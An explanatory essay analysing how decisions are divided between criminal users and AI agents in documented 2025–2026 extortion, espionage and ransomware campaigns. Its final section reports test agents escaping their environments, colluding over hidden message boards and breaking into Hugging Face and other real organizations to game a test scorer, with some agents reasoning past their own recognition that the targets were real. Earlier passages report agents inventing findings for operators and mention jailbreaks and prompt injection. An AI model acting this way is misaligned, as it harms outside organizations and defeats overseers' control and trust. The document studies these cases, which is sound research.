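# Where human misuse ends and autonomous agent behavior begins in delegated operations

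## What does it mean to hand a criminal operation to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human input. Most of what people do with agents is ordinary work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. But someone can also tell an agent to extort money from a company and let it decide how to break in, what to steal, how much to demand and even which company to target. This is a delegated operation, in which the user sets the goal and the agent makes some or all of the later decisions.

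When a criminal operation is delegated to an AI agent, the harm comes from both the person who wanted the crime committed and the agent that worked out how to commit it. Lawyers, AI companies and the people who keep databases of AI incidents have mostly dealt with these two sources separately. Whether that approach still works depends on what the person and the agent each decided in a given case, and therefore on how agents operate.

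### From a goal to a series of steps

On its own, a language model only produces text, which a person has to read and act on. An agent replaces that person with a control program, called the harness. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, describes the loop this program runs. The harness sends the model the user's request and a record of every action so far with its result. The model replies with the next action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model replies that the task is complete.

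When an agent carries out a task, nobody has to write the plan in advance. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a better mobile phone contract. The agent would fetch a list of contracts from a comparison site, pick one, authorize the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange payment of the cancellation fee. The user wrote one line, and the agent chose the contract, which is probably the decision that matters most to the user.

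*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes much of the skill for this to the companies that train the models; the harness does not supply it. These companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. This improves the model's planning and tool use. The skill isn't specific to lawful goals, so an agent that can find out why a server keeps failing can probably also find a way to break into one.

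The user is the person or group who gives the agent its goal, which in a case of misuse is the criminal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also counts an AI as a user when it issues a request to another agent. Large campaigns may well contain chains of such requests, but for questions of guilt, the user who matters is the person at the top. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its safeguards, though someone else may have built the harness. An agent "decides" something, in a sense that need not imply a mind, when its output settles a matter that no person's instruction had settled.

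### What shapes the agent's choices

No instruction covers everything an agent will have to decide. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this problem to a familiar one with human agents. If you tell an assistant to send a document by overnight mail and don't name a courier, the assistant may pick any reasonable one. The law calls this implied authority. A criminal's instructions also have gaps, often large ones. An order to get into a company's network leaves open whether to attack a server or trick an employee, so the agent has to choose.

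How a model responds to a request depends heavily on its developer. A freshly trained model imitates the text it learned from. To make it helpful, honest and harmless, developers then train it on examples of preferred answers, and after that on ratings from people or another model. The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see, and sometimes adds filters that block harmful requests or outputs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies a term from the study of organizations to the result: the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. According to the paper, safety training and system instructions define this zone in current AI systems, and the model complies with any request that does not trigger a hard violation.

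Riedl and Desai name two ways criminals can get around this. One is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to override its safety training. The other is a base model that never had such training, which the criminal runs on his own hardware. The base model seems the weaker choice for a long operation, since it also missed the later training in planning and tool use. Someone with a copy of a fully trained model may do better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), notes that a little further training can often remove a model's safeguards. The developer's influence therefore varies a lot from case to case.

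The rest depends on what the agent finds as it works, because each result goes back into the record and affects the next step. If a server is well defended, the agent may try employees' inboxes instead, and if it finds a copy of the victim's insurance policy, it may use that to set the ransom. The agent's permissions matter too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists running code, moving money and opening accounts among those that determine how much damage a system could do. An attacker can also redirect the agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads and then follows against its user's wishes. In principle, a victim could do this to an extortionist's agent.

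All of this continues while the agent runs, so the opening instruction does not settle who will make each decision. Anthropic's study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, gives some idea of how much this division shifts. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent also handed decisions back, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Across customers' own agents, a human took part in 87% of actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. These users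 are mostly programmers doing lawful work, and criminals may behave differently. Still, finding out who made a particular decision will usually require the record of the whole run.

### The decisions in an operation

A criminal operation of this kind involves at least six decisions:

- the goal, meaning what the operation is for
- the victims
- the methods
- what to take
- what to demand
- when to stop

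How much a user delegates depends on how many of these they leave to the agent. Writing about delegation in general, Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish fine-grained requests from coarse ones, which leave the agent to break down the task itself. They also treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the work. But they are writing about legitimate organizations, and it is much harder to say whether a criminal can shed any responsibility this way.

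Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named for the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, then an approver who steps in only when the agent needs consent or gets stuck. At the highest level, the user is an observer who only watches. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action.

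That scale measures how involved the user is during the run, which is related to who made the decisions but can differ from it. A criminal who writes a detailed plan, names the victim and the sum, and then leaves the agent to run counts as an observer on the scale, despite having delegated very few decisions. One who watches the run and approves whatever the agent proposes counts as more involved, but may have supplied only the goal.

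The decision to stop is easy to overlook, but whoever makes it effectively determines how many victims there are. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete, and "extort money from businesses" has no obvious end point.

### One extortion campaign in four versions

A user might want to extort money from a firm by breaking into its network, copying private files and threatening to publish them.

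Suppose the user directs every step. He names an accounting firm, tells the agent which server to scan and which known flaw to try, points out the client files to copy, and dictates a note demanding $50,000 within ten days. The agent writes the code and edits the note quickly and skillfully, but the user made all of those decisions.

In another case, the user picks the victim but leaves the methods to the agent. The user names the same firm and the same sum, and tells the agent to take something the firm would pay to keep private. The agent tries to get into the server, fails, and sends a bookkeeper a forged invoice instead. The agent also chooses which files to take, because only it sees what is in the folders.

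A user can also state only the criminal goal, such as extorting money from businesses and sending it to a given account. The agent draws up a list of targets, breaks in, reads the files, sets each demand by what the victim seems able to pay, and then moves on to the next firm or stops. The user may learn who the victims were only when the money arrives, or not at all.

Finally, the user gives the agent a lawful goal of making $100,000 by the end of the month, and provides a server and a bank account. The agent loses money trading and earns too slowly from freelance work. It then finds a firm's exposed client files and turns to extortion.

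| Decision | User directs every step | User picks the victim, agent the methods | User states only the criminal goal | User states a lawful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To extort someone | User | User | User | Agent |
| Victims | User | User | Agent | Agent |
| Methods | User | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| What to take | User | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| What to demand | User | User | Agent | Agent |
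| When to stop | User | User | Agent | Agent |

Real cases will be less clear-cut. A user who states only the criminal goal might add that hospitals are off limits, and an instruction like "make money, I don't care how" falls somewhere between a lawful goal and a criminal one. The rows also aren't equally significant. Letting an agent choose the victim seems a bigger step than letting it choose which software flaw to exploit.

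The version with the lawful goal follows a familiar pattern, though it may look far-fetched. Gabriel and colleagues recall an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly crashing into point-scoring objects instead of finishing the race, and an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code to remove a strict time limit. Riedl and Desai discuss a hypothetical in which a user asks how to get out of a boring class and the agent phones in a bomb threat. They considered such an outcome increasingly unlikely because safety training concentrates on overt harms like this one. But they were extrapolating from chatbots in 2025, when agents were still new. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described a growing number of incidents with agents.

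### Misuse, misalignment and autonomy

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. It is present whenever the user wants the extortion, however much of it he leaves to the agent.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. The agent that was told to make money and chose extortion is misaligned. In criminal cases, the developer and the user want opposite things. An agent that extorts the accounting firm as instructed does what its user intended and what its developer tried to prevent, so calling it "aligned" makes sense only if one says with whom. Alignment with the user does not protect against misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues this for future, more general systems.

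Autonomy risk, the risk from an AI system acting without human direction, has two senses. One concerns the system's ability to carry out a long operation alone, and the other concerns its tendency to act against its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these capability and propensity, and states that a severe loss of control would require both. Other writers are less careful to say which they mean. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) uses "autonomy risks" in the tendency sense, for AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals, while Feng and colleagues quote a policy from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, that uses the phrase "low-level autonomous capabilities", which is the ability sense. The distinction is important for delegated crime because an agent that runs a whole extortion campaign on request is highly capable of acting alone but need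 not have any tendency to disobey.

Companies handle misuse and misalignment separately because the defenses differ. A developer defends against criminal customers by restricting access, training the model to refuse, and monitoring for abuse. It defends against a misaligned model by working on the training itself and treating the model as an insider it cannot trust. Governments have a similar reason to separate the two, since misuse requires action against people with bad intent and misalignment requires action on faulty systems. The International AI Safety Report also covers malicious use and malfunctions in separate chapters.

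Shah and colleagues, who set out that reasoning for Google DeepMind, expect many concrete scenarios to mix the areas. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. In a delegated crime, the criminal recruits the system.

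## How much did the AI decide in the criminal campaigns documented so far?

In the campaigns that developers and security firms described between August 2025 and November 2026, AI agents chose most of the technical methods and often decided what to steal. As far as anyone can tell, people set the goals and nearly always picked the victims. No published case clearly shows an agent choosing the victims, the methods and the demands, although an extortion campaign from the summer of 2025 came fairly close.

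These accounts all rest on incomplete evidence. A developer such as Anthropic can read what a customer typed and what its model did in reply, but it can't see what the customer did elsewhere, including with other companies' models. A security firm usually sees the commands that reach the victim's machines and has to work out from their timing and style whether a person or a model wrote them. Security firms also sell protection against these attacks, which gives them some reason to make a new case sound dramatic.

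### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

The earliest of these cases appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Someone had used Claude Code to break into organizations, copy their private data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic, which tracks the actor as GTG-2002, counted at least 17 organizations that the campaign may have hit within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

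The user gave the agent plenty of direction. An instruction file that Claude Code took into account in every session contained a false story about authorized security testing, a set of preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. In mock-ups of the agent's session notes, which Anthropic published with identifying details removed, the user asks for specific things, such as financial systems and citizens' records, and wants the agent to move on to the next victim when it finishes with one.

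Even so, Anthropic described the file as a guide to the user's preferences and concluded that Claude Code itself worked out how to get into networks, which data to copy and how to frame the threats.

It is harder to say who chose the victims. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, and Anthropic called the targeting opportunistic, so the user probably didn't start with a list of 17 names. An organization became a victim because its gateway was vulnerable and, presumably, because it ranked well under the user's criteria. The user wrote those criteria, and the agent did much of the work of applying them. The user therefore decided more than if they had only told the agent to extort businesses, but less than if they had named a particular accounting firm.

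Claude Code read the victims' stolen financial records and calculated how much each could be made to pay. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the same report that some exceeded $500,000. The notes included deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and threats tailored to the regulations in each victim's industry.

The agent also wrote what it called "profit plans", which compared ways of making money from a victim: extorting the organization, selling its data to other criminals, or targeting people named in the files. The mock-up of one plan includes an estimate of the chance of success and ends with a recommendation, so the user apparently made the final decision. But Anthropic did not report how often the user changed a sum or overruled a plan. If the user never changed the sums, the agent in effect set the ransoms.

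Anthropic's descriptions of the human role are hard to reconcile. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. Both statements can be true if Klein was describing who carried out the work and the later report was describing who directed it. But by then Anthropic also had a newer case to present as an escalation, and describing more human involvement in the older one sharpened the contrast.

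### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes that newer case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it labeled GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group made no demands because its aim was spying.

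Human operators chose the targets and entered them into a program that the group had built around Claude Code, which then set Claude to work. Anthropic estimated that from that point Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The company based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second.

The operators stepped in at fixed points to approve the move from surveying a target to breaking in, authorize the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and make the final decisions about what data to take and keep. In a summary published with the report, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

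Anthropic gave two examples of how much time Claude and the human operator each spent. In one, Claude spent one to four hours surveying a target, finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, extracting records and sorting them by their value as intelligence, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes and approved the final selection.

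These figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to who made the decisions. A person can decide to attack a government agency in ten minutes, and that decision matters more than the hours of technical work that follow. But someone who spends five minutes reviewing six hours of work has to rely on the agent's summary of it.

Claude's summaries were also unreliable, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic treats this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check everything. It also complicates the idea of human approval, since an operator who approved a step because of an invented finding made the decision, but the agent had largely determined what it would be.

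Some of the decisions also came from the group's own software, which tracked each campaign, moved it from one phase to the next and gave Claude tasks that individually looked like routine security work. The people who wrote that software therefore decided at least part of the order of events, even if no one was watching when it ran.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. If the operators did much of their planning elsewhere or used other tools, the human share of the whole campaign was larger than 10 to 20%. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams after the initial break-ins, which gives some reason to suspect this.

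### An account that may have picked its own targets

In late February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The security company StepSecurity found that over ten days the account scanned public projects for an exploitable weakness in their automated workflows and targeted at least seven, including some belonging to Microsoft and Datadog. According to SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise*, the scan covered about 47,000 projects. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog found the account's malicious submissions in two of the company's projects.

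With that many candidates, it seems unlikely that a person selected the victims by hand. But that doesn't mean an agent used judgment to choose them. Since the 1980s, computer worms have used a fixed test, written by a person, to spread to whatever vulnerable machines they could reach. The choice of victims was delegated to the model only if it weighed up which projects were worth attacking, and nothing published so far establishes that it did.

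The evidence that the account acted independently is also weak, because whoever set it up could have written anything in its profile. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes it only as "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The account demanded nothing from its victims, so even if the agent did act independently, the case shows it choosing victims and methods but not deciding what to demand.

### JadePuffer

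Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can sell the key. In 2025, researchers at New York University built a prototype run by language models, but it was an experiment and harmed nobody (OECD, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, 2025). On July 1, 2026, the cloud security firm Sysdig announced a real attack and named whoever was behind it JadePuffer. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, called the attack the first documented extortion operation that a language model had driven from end to end.

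The agent got into one server, used it to reach a separate production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 pieces of code in the process. When a login failed, it found the cause and issued corrected code 31 seconds later, faster than a person could have written it.

Sysdig also had a more direct test. Clark explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that his team plants ordinary paragraphs of text, sometimes in rare languages, that mention a file's location. A conventional script can't extract the location from the prose, but a language model can, and the agent in this attack went to that location.

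This is good evidence that a model chose the methods. The model also seems to have chosen what to destroy. Comments in its code ranked databases by return on investment and singled out the largest for deletion. According to the comments, the agent had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no sign of a copy.

Within a week of the announcement, Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation and provided its servers (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* set out to correct news coverage that had described the attack as running without any human oversight. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's credentials that it had not found in the victim's systems, so someone had probably obtained them earlier and supplied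 them. "End to end" therefore covers the attack from the first break-in to the ransom note, but not the choice of victim.

Paying the ransom would not have brought the data back. According to Clark, the code generated a random key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reported that the security company NCC Group also concluded that neither side could have recovered the data.

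The ransom might not have reached the operator. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so it appears many times in language models' training data. But it is also a working wallet, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received, and its owner has moved every deposit on immediately. According to Clark, the agent may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator may have supplied it. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions and cannot tell which explanation is right.

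The answer would largely settle who made the demand, because an operator who did not even specify where the money should go had left almost everything to the agent. The note as Clark reproduces it also names no sum, so it contains nothing like the calculated ransoms of 2025.

Several outsiders thought people were making too much of the case. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who complained that the name given to the operator was being used for the agent. Walton thought the lost key and the odd payment address suggested an amateur who had set a model running without checking the basics. He also warned that talk of agents picking their own targets would draw attention away from criminals who can be held accountable. NCC Group raised the possibility that the attack was a proof of concept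 and never meant to make money. Brandefense (2026), another security company, noted that everything known about the incident comes from one firm.

These criticisms leave Sysdig's technical finding mostly intact, but they make it harder to infer from the lost key what the operator wanted. A careless agent or a careless person could have lost it by mistake, and someone running a test might not have cared about losing it. Clark himself said on the podcast that "there's always a human behind it", even though his firm now tracks more than 100 attackers who use language models in this way.

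The same operator came back in July. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, linked the attacks by the contact email address in the ransom note. This time the operator had a purpose-built encryption program that locked up the key in a form its owner could later open, along with a ready-made note and labels for keeping track of machines. The agent still had to find a way to run the program on the victim's server, and did so in under five and a half minutes after several failed attempts. But the encryption method and the wording of the note were now fixed before it started, so it had less to decide on those two points than in June. Operators who gain experience may well take decisions back, at least where the agent has done badly.

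### General goals and standing orders

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so the criminals in them probably delegated more to AI than a typical criminal does.

One set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. Anthropic groups these users as GTG-50014. They often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from and gave the agent only a general goal, such as making use of a stolen login or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent then examined the systems it found, wrote and ran its own code, and kept going until it had finished.

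One affiliate broke into an online software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work in a further theft that reached more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours. Probably no one, human or AI, considered most of those victims individually. They became victims because they used the same supplier, and the user's decision to target that supplier effectively selected them all.

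Among these cases, an agent came closest to finding its own victims in the work of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. The group's members chose the sectors, and an automated process searched them for exposed systems. Each round's findings went into a stored memory and expanded the target list for the next round, so the list could come to include organizations that nobody in the group had named.

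An organization on that list was not necessarily a victim. The automated searches covered foreign governments and diplomatic agencies, but when members of the group took part in a break-in themselves, their targets were all inside China. Anthropic's account is less clear about who decided to go further against a government agency in Southeast Asia, from which the group took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses.

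The amount the AI decided varied widely across Anthropic's cyber cases. A Russian espionage group had a person make each targeting decision but let agents rebuild its malware whenever security software began to detect it. Other operations ran for hours or days with very little supervision. Even in these, Anthropic concluded, people stayed heavily involved in selecting targets, turning the results into money and reviewing what the agents had found. Choosing a victim takes a person very little time and affects both the payoff and the risk of arrest, so delegating it offers little benefit.

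Anthropic also found that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. An agent's share of the decisions is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an operation does. In Anthropic's view, autonomy mainly changes the cost of each attack and how many attacks one person can run.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected logs that AI tools had left on the computers of attackers who failed to secure them. These logs can show what a user asked for, which Sysdig could not see. One man running a bulk email operation of doubtful legality often specified only the result he wanted. One of his complete instructions was "u need to do it all", and the model was supposed to inspect the server, choose an approach, make the changes and check them.

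Another user, a Spanish speaker, built a permanent agent with the persona of a criminal hacker named Alex and had it work through a list of small applications that run inside Telegram. In at least one case, the agent copied the records of more than 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal of funds. According to its log, it also defaced a victim's bot and watched the effect on payments. The user had supplied the criminal purpose and taught the agent a method, but there is no sign that anyone ordered the defacement.

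Talos also recovered a toolkit called Hephaestus that ran operations without a human operator, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. It was used in a series of break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia. Hephaestus resembles the toolkits of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, and Talos could not always tell paid testers from criminals who claimed to be testers. It is therefore a good example of unattended operation but a weaker example of delegated crime.

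### The attack on British schools

The most recent case dates from September 2026. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's study for the security company Bitdefender, examines a break-in at a group of schools in the United Kingdom by someone using the 3AM ransomware. Baciu's evidence for who decided what comes mainly from the timing of the commands. When a command failed, the next attempt followed 40 to 101 seconds later, and a complete rewrite took no longer than a small correction, whereas moving on to a new task took minutes. On one day, the simpler commands before a run of retries came two to sixteen minutes apart.

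Baciu reads this as a person choosing each next step and a model dealing with the failures, but calls that an interpretation. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands back and forth by hand. If that interpretation is right, this attacker delegated much less than the JadePuffer operator had a few months earlier, so newer cases don't always involve more autonomy.

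### Who decided what

The table sets the main cases against the six decisions in an operation. Several entries are inferences from incomplete evidence.

| Case | Goal | Victims | Methods | What to take or destroy | What to demand | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion, 2025 | User | Shared: user's criteria, agent's scans | Mostly agent | Mostly agent | Agent proposed; user's role unclear | Unclear |
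| GTG-1002, espionage, 2025 | User | User | Agent, with user's approval to break in | Agent proposed, user approved | No demand | Probably user |
| hackerbot-claw, early 2026 | Unknown | Possibly agent | Possibly agent | Unknown | No demand | Unknown |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | User | User | Agent | Agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | User | Probably user | Shared: user's program, agent's route | Mostly fixed in the program | Fixed in the note | Unclear |
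| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | User | Mostly user; some followed from a supplier | Mostly agent | Shared | Probably user | Often agent, within each task |
| GTG-10007, espionage, 2026 | User | Shared: agents widened the list | Shared | Unclear | No demand | Unclear |
| "Alex" agent, 2026 | User | Probably user | Mostly agent | Agent, in at least one case | No known demand | Unknown |
| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | User | Probably user | Shared: user chose steps, agent retried | Unknown | Unknown | Probably user |

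GTG-2002, the oldest case in the table, is still the closest to a person handing an entire criminal goal to an AI. However, the user limited the AI's choice of victims by supplying a ranking scheme, and may have approved every ransom demand. In the JadePuffer attack of June 2026, the AI decided more about the methods, and possibly about the demand, but a person picked the victim.

The lack of a documented case of complete delegation is weak evidence that none exists. Someone who delegates everything types very little, so the model's developer has less to notice, and the developer sees nothing if criminals run the model on their own hardware. A security firm examining the victim's server would see much the same commands whether a person or an agent had picked that server. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the absence of cases either, since Talos points out that models have already escaped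 from an authorized test and broken into outside systems to reach their objective, with no criminal user involved.

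## What happened when agents broke into systems without a criminal user?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had asked them to do this; OpenAI had told them to attack practice programs, and they turned to Hugging Face because it might hold something that would help them pass the test. For about a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it or whether a criminal had sent them.

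More cases became public over the next two months. Anthropic found that its models had entered three organizations' systems during tests, and outside researchers found agents trying to break into government and university websites while looking up statistics. As far as anyone can tell, no one involved wanted a crime committed.

### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. METR, which evaluates AI models, published the best outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to the review, agents were instructed to use only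 the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests and without the filters that normally block such work (OpenAI, 2026). About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that the company had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

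Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Each agent was meant to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages, and METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

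The agents also got out of the test environment and onto the open internet. From July 11 to July 13, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which recorded more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

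The agents therefore chose the victim, a decision criminals have nearly always kept for themselves. They also chose the methods and what to take. They made no demand, and most didn't choose when to stop. A large group went silent at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Some agents spent much of their time directing others. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work. The chain of requests began with a test, whereas in a criminal campaign it would begin with a person who wanted the crime.

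### What the agents were after

METR found that the agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records showing how an automated scorer would check their work. OpenAI had first said the models went there for the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. They had also read the published paper on the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it.

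OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Under both explanations the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but METR's seems better supported because it accounts for why agents that already had their flags kept going. It rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that some agents did seek solutions to particular tasks, while others sought credentials or infrastructure to share.

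The investigators acknowledge a weakness in their review. They had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the analysis. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have if it had lied.

OpenAI judged the agents' actions to be "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' written reasoning supports this, because it shows them recognizing the limits of the task and crossing them anyway. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against its goal. Another held back because its instructions covered a practice target and not a real company, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack clearly unethical. But METR found that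 more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in.

### The delay in finding out who did it

Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone outside OpenAI could have known where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the entire intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one.

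Both possibilities suggest a malicious user, which was a reasonable guess because Sysdig had announced the JadePuffer attack only two weeks earlier. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still compared the intrusion with earlier attacks that had used AI to write code or phishing emails.

OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server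 and the same account with the outside service.

OpenAI announced on July 21 that the models were its own. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder. It's unclear, though, whether anyone commits a crime when no person wanted the break-in.

Ten days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The company had a log of the attacker's actions, had reconstructed the attack in hours, and had correctly concluded that an AI did it. But the log didn't include the instruction that started the agents. If an extortionist or a spy had told an agent to break into Hugging Face, the company would have seen much the same thing. Even finding the name of an OpenAI server would not have ruled out a criminal misusing OpenAI's systems.

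OpenAI's records settled whether anyone had meant to attack Hugging Face. They were available because OpenAI had run the agents itself, still had their files and came forward. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model on someone's own hardware, Hugging Face might still not know.

When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's defensive purpose was not evident from those commands, just as an attacker's purpose was not evident to Hugging Face. It had to use GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines instead.

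### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest run dated from April. When Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, the company had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

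In all six runs, Claude was playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. So these models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment, and they had reason to believe that whatever they found was part of the game.

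Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognized each time that the system was real, and each time it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
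- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

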